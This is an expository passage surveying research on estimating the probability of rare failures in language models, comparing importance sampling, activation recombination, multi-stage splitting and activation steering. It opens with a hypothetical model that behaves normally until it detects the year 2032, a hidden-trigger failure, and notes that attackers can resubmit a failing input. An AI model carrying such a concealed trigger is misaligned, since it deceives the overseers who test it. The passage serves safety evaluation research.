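Some failures may be so rare that neither random tests nor searches find them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. To trigger this in training, someone would have to give the model convincing evidence of a date that hasn't arrived. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes methods that use the model's internals to estimate the probability of such a failure without finding an input that causes it. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

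Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens that the model would rank first on only one in 100,000 to one in a billion random inputs. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, inputs. They then gave two kinds of method a much smaller budget:

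- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are.
- Activation extrapolation studies the activations from ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would produce the token. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so that 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations.

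Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. That was disappointing for the proposal, because importance sampling still requires finding inputs that cause the failure.

But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using some of the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided this but tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent.

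Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of typical activations and keeps those that bring the token closest to ranking first. It then makes varied copies of them, keeps the best again, and repeats this until the token ranks first. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that pass each stage. If half pass at each of 30 stages, the estimate is $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion.

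When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be what a safety audit needs. The new method badly underestimated some probabilities because it relies on a simplified description of how activations vary.

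*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) provides cleaner evidence that a network's internals can help. In networks with random weights, calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer gave better estimates of a rare output's probability than sampling did when that probability was below one divided by the number of samples. Trained networks have much more complicated structure, so it's unclear how far this result extends to them.

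Angell, Singhal and colleagues study a different kind of rare failure in larger language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. A model that picks its words partly at random may answer a request safely almost every time but harmfully once in a very large number of tries. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration when estimating the risk. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the unaltered model to fail, but it measures the risk for one request at a time and doesn't find dangerous requests.

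Estimating a model's failure rate lets us require very few errors instead of none, but the estimate applies to only one distribution of inputs. Suppose a model fails on one in a trillion inputs. If an attacker or a change in circumstances makes each input at most a million times as likely as before, the failure rate will be at most one in a million. But an attacker who can submit any input can submit the same failing one every time.

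The method also needs a precise test for failure. It is easy to check whether a certain token came first, but developers would probably have to train another model to check whether a plan would be catastrophic. That model would have the same weakness as the other learned judges.
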